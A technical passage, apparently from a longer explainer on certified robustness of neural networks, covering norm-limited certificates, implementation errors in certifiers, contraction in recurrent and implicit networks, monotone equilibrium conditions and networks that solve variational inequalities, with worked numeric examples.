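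The certificates also cover only changes that are small in the chosen norm. Shifting one-pixel black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 1. The Euclidean distance is √3,072, or about 55, which is nearly 400 times the radius of 36/255. Other distances can help in some applications. For example, Brau and colleagues describe a method for text classifiers that certifies how many edits a sentence can undergo before its classification changes. But someone must still choose the distance in advance, and no norm covers every change that preserves an image's meaning.

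Finally, implementation errors can break a guarantee by construction. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early underestimates the norm and overstates the certified radius. For a matrix that stretches two coordinates by 2 and 1, starting from the vector (0.1, 1) gives an estimate of 1.19 after one round instead of the true norm of 2, which would make the certified radius 68% too large. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports exploitable errors in earlier implementations. According to Brau and colleagues, one demonstration certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58 even though attacks found adversarial examples within it. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier and proved its code correct in Dafny, a language for verified programs.

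Low-precision arithmetic poses a similar risk for LipNeXt, which trains in a 16-bit format. A 0.4% error in the norm of each of 32 layers would compound to 14%. A certifier can account for this by computing the norms of the final weights with guaranteed rounding and dividing the certified radius by their product.

### What contraction guarantees

In a feedback loop or a recurrent network, the output returns as an input, so small differences can persist or grow. Biases and disturbances may also move or remove the system's fixed point, so Wang and colleagues compare pairs of runs instead of measuring distance from that point. If each step is a contraction with constant q < 1 and both runs receive the same inputs, the distance between them after k steps is at most q^k times the initial distance.

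Implicit networks depend on the same fact. Instead of passing an input through a list of layers, an implicit network finds a hidden vector z that satisfies

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b),

and then computes the output from z. An ordinary feed-forward network is the special case in which z contains all the hidden layers and W connects each layer only to the next. In general, W can contain loops, and the equation may have no solution or several. With one neuron, z = max(0, z + 1) has no solution, and z = max(0, z) has infinitely many.

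If ‖W‖ = q < 1 and σ is nonexpansive, the equation has exactly one solution. Any two solutions z and z′ would satisfy ‖z − z′‖ ≤ q‖z − z′‖, so they must be equal. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly from any starting point converges to the solution, because each step is at most q times as long as the one before. Each application also multiplies the distance to the solution by at most q.

For example, let

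z_1 = max(0, 0.5z_2 + 1) and z_2 = max(0, −0.5z_1 + 1).

Here ‖W‖ = 0.5 and the solution is (1.2, 0.4).

| Step | z_1 | z_2 | Distance to the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.265 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.316 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.158 |
| 4 | 1.125 | 0.375 | 0.079 |

With q = 0.5, the error halves at every step, so 20 steps reduce it by a factor of a million. With q = 0.99, that reduction could take 1,375 steps. The contraction also limits how much a change in x can change z. Since ‖Δz‖ ≤ q‖Δz‖ + ‖U‖‖Δx‖, the map from x to z has Lipschitz constant at most ‖U‖/(1 − q).

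### Weaker conditions for implicit networks

The condition ‖W‖ < 1 rules out many well-behaved networks. For instance, z = max(0, −3z + 1) has the single solution z = 0.25, even though the weight is −3. Ezra Winston and Zico Kolter's monotone operator equilibrium networks, from 2020, allow such cases. They require only that, for some γ > 0,

vᵀ(I − W)v ≥ γ‖v‖² for every vector v.

Training can enforce this without projection by setting W = (1 − γ)I − CᵀC + S − Sᵀ, where C and S are unconstrained. The term S − Sᵀ contributes nothing to vᵀWv, so it can be arbitrarily large.

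Summing the slope inequality Δz_i((WΔz + UΔx)_i − Δz_i) ≥ 0 over all neurons gives Δzᵀ(I − W)Δz ≤ ΔzᵀUΔx, so γ‖Δz‖ ≤ ‖U‖‖Δx‖. The Lipschitz constant from x to z is at most ‖U‖/γ. If Δx = 0, then Δz = 0, so each x has at most one solution.

Plain repetition may not find it. In the example with weight −3, starting at 0 gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A smaller step solves the problem for ReLUs:

z ← max(0, z − η((I − W)z − Ux − b)).

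This is a contraction if 0 < η < 2γ/‖I − W‖², where the upper bound is 0.5 in the example. With η = 0.2, the values are 0, 0.2, 0.24, 0.248, approaching 0.25.

Saber Jafarpour and colleagues developed a similar condition for the ∞-norm in 2021. They add each neuron's signed weight on itself to the absolute values of its weights from all the other neurons. If the largest of these sums, μ, is below 1, the network has exactly one solution, and the Lipschitz constant from x to z is at most ‖U‖/(1 − μ) in the ∞-norm, which certifies boxes directly.

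Neither condition implies the other. If W has the rows (0, 5) and (−5, 0), then vᵀWv = 0, so the monotone condition holds with γ = 1, but μ = 5, so the condition on μ fails. If one neuron feeds five others with weight 0.9 and there are no other connections, then μ = 0.9, but the monotone condition fails. Rescaling the neurons can sometimes make a failing condition hold.

### Networks that solve variational inequalities

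Combettes and Pesquet studied repeated layers before they derived their Lipschitz bounds. *Deep Neural Network Structures Solving Variational Inequalities* (2018) analyzes what happens as the number of layers grows without limit, including cases where the layers are nonexpansive but not contractive.

Nonexpansiveness alone does not guarantee convergence. A layer that swaps two positive numbers alternates forever between (1, 0) and (0, 1). But if the layer is an averaged operator with α < 1 and has at least one fixed point, repeating it converges to a fixed point. For a single ReLU layer σ(Wx + b), a sufficient condition is

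‖W − 2(1 − α)I‖ + ‖W‖ ≤ 2α.

This follows from writing the ReLU as ½t + ½|t| and subtracting (1 − α)x from the layer. At α = 1 the condition reduces to ‖W‖ ≤ 1. A diagonal W with entries 1 and 0.5 satisfies the condition at α = 0.625, so the iteration converges whenever a fixed point exists, even though ‖W‖ = 1. The swap satisfies this condition only at α = 1.

The limit x satisfies x = max(0, Wx + b). This is equivalent to x ≥ 0 together with

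(x − Wx − b)ᵀ(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y ≥ 0,

which is a variational inequality. If W is symmetric and ‖W‖ ≤ 1, its solutions are the points that minimize ½xᵀ(I − W)x − bᵀx over x ≥ 0. Otherwise there may be no single function that the network minimizes.

The example with solution (1.2, 0.4) is of the second kind. It describes a game in which one player chooses z_1 ≥ 0 to minimize ½z_1² − (0.5z_2 + 1)z_1, and the other chooses z_2 ≥ 0 to minimize ½z_2² − (1 − 0.5z_1)z_2. Each layer computes both players' best responses to the previous choices. The solution is the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.
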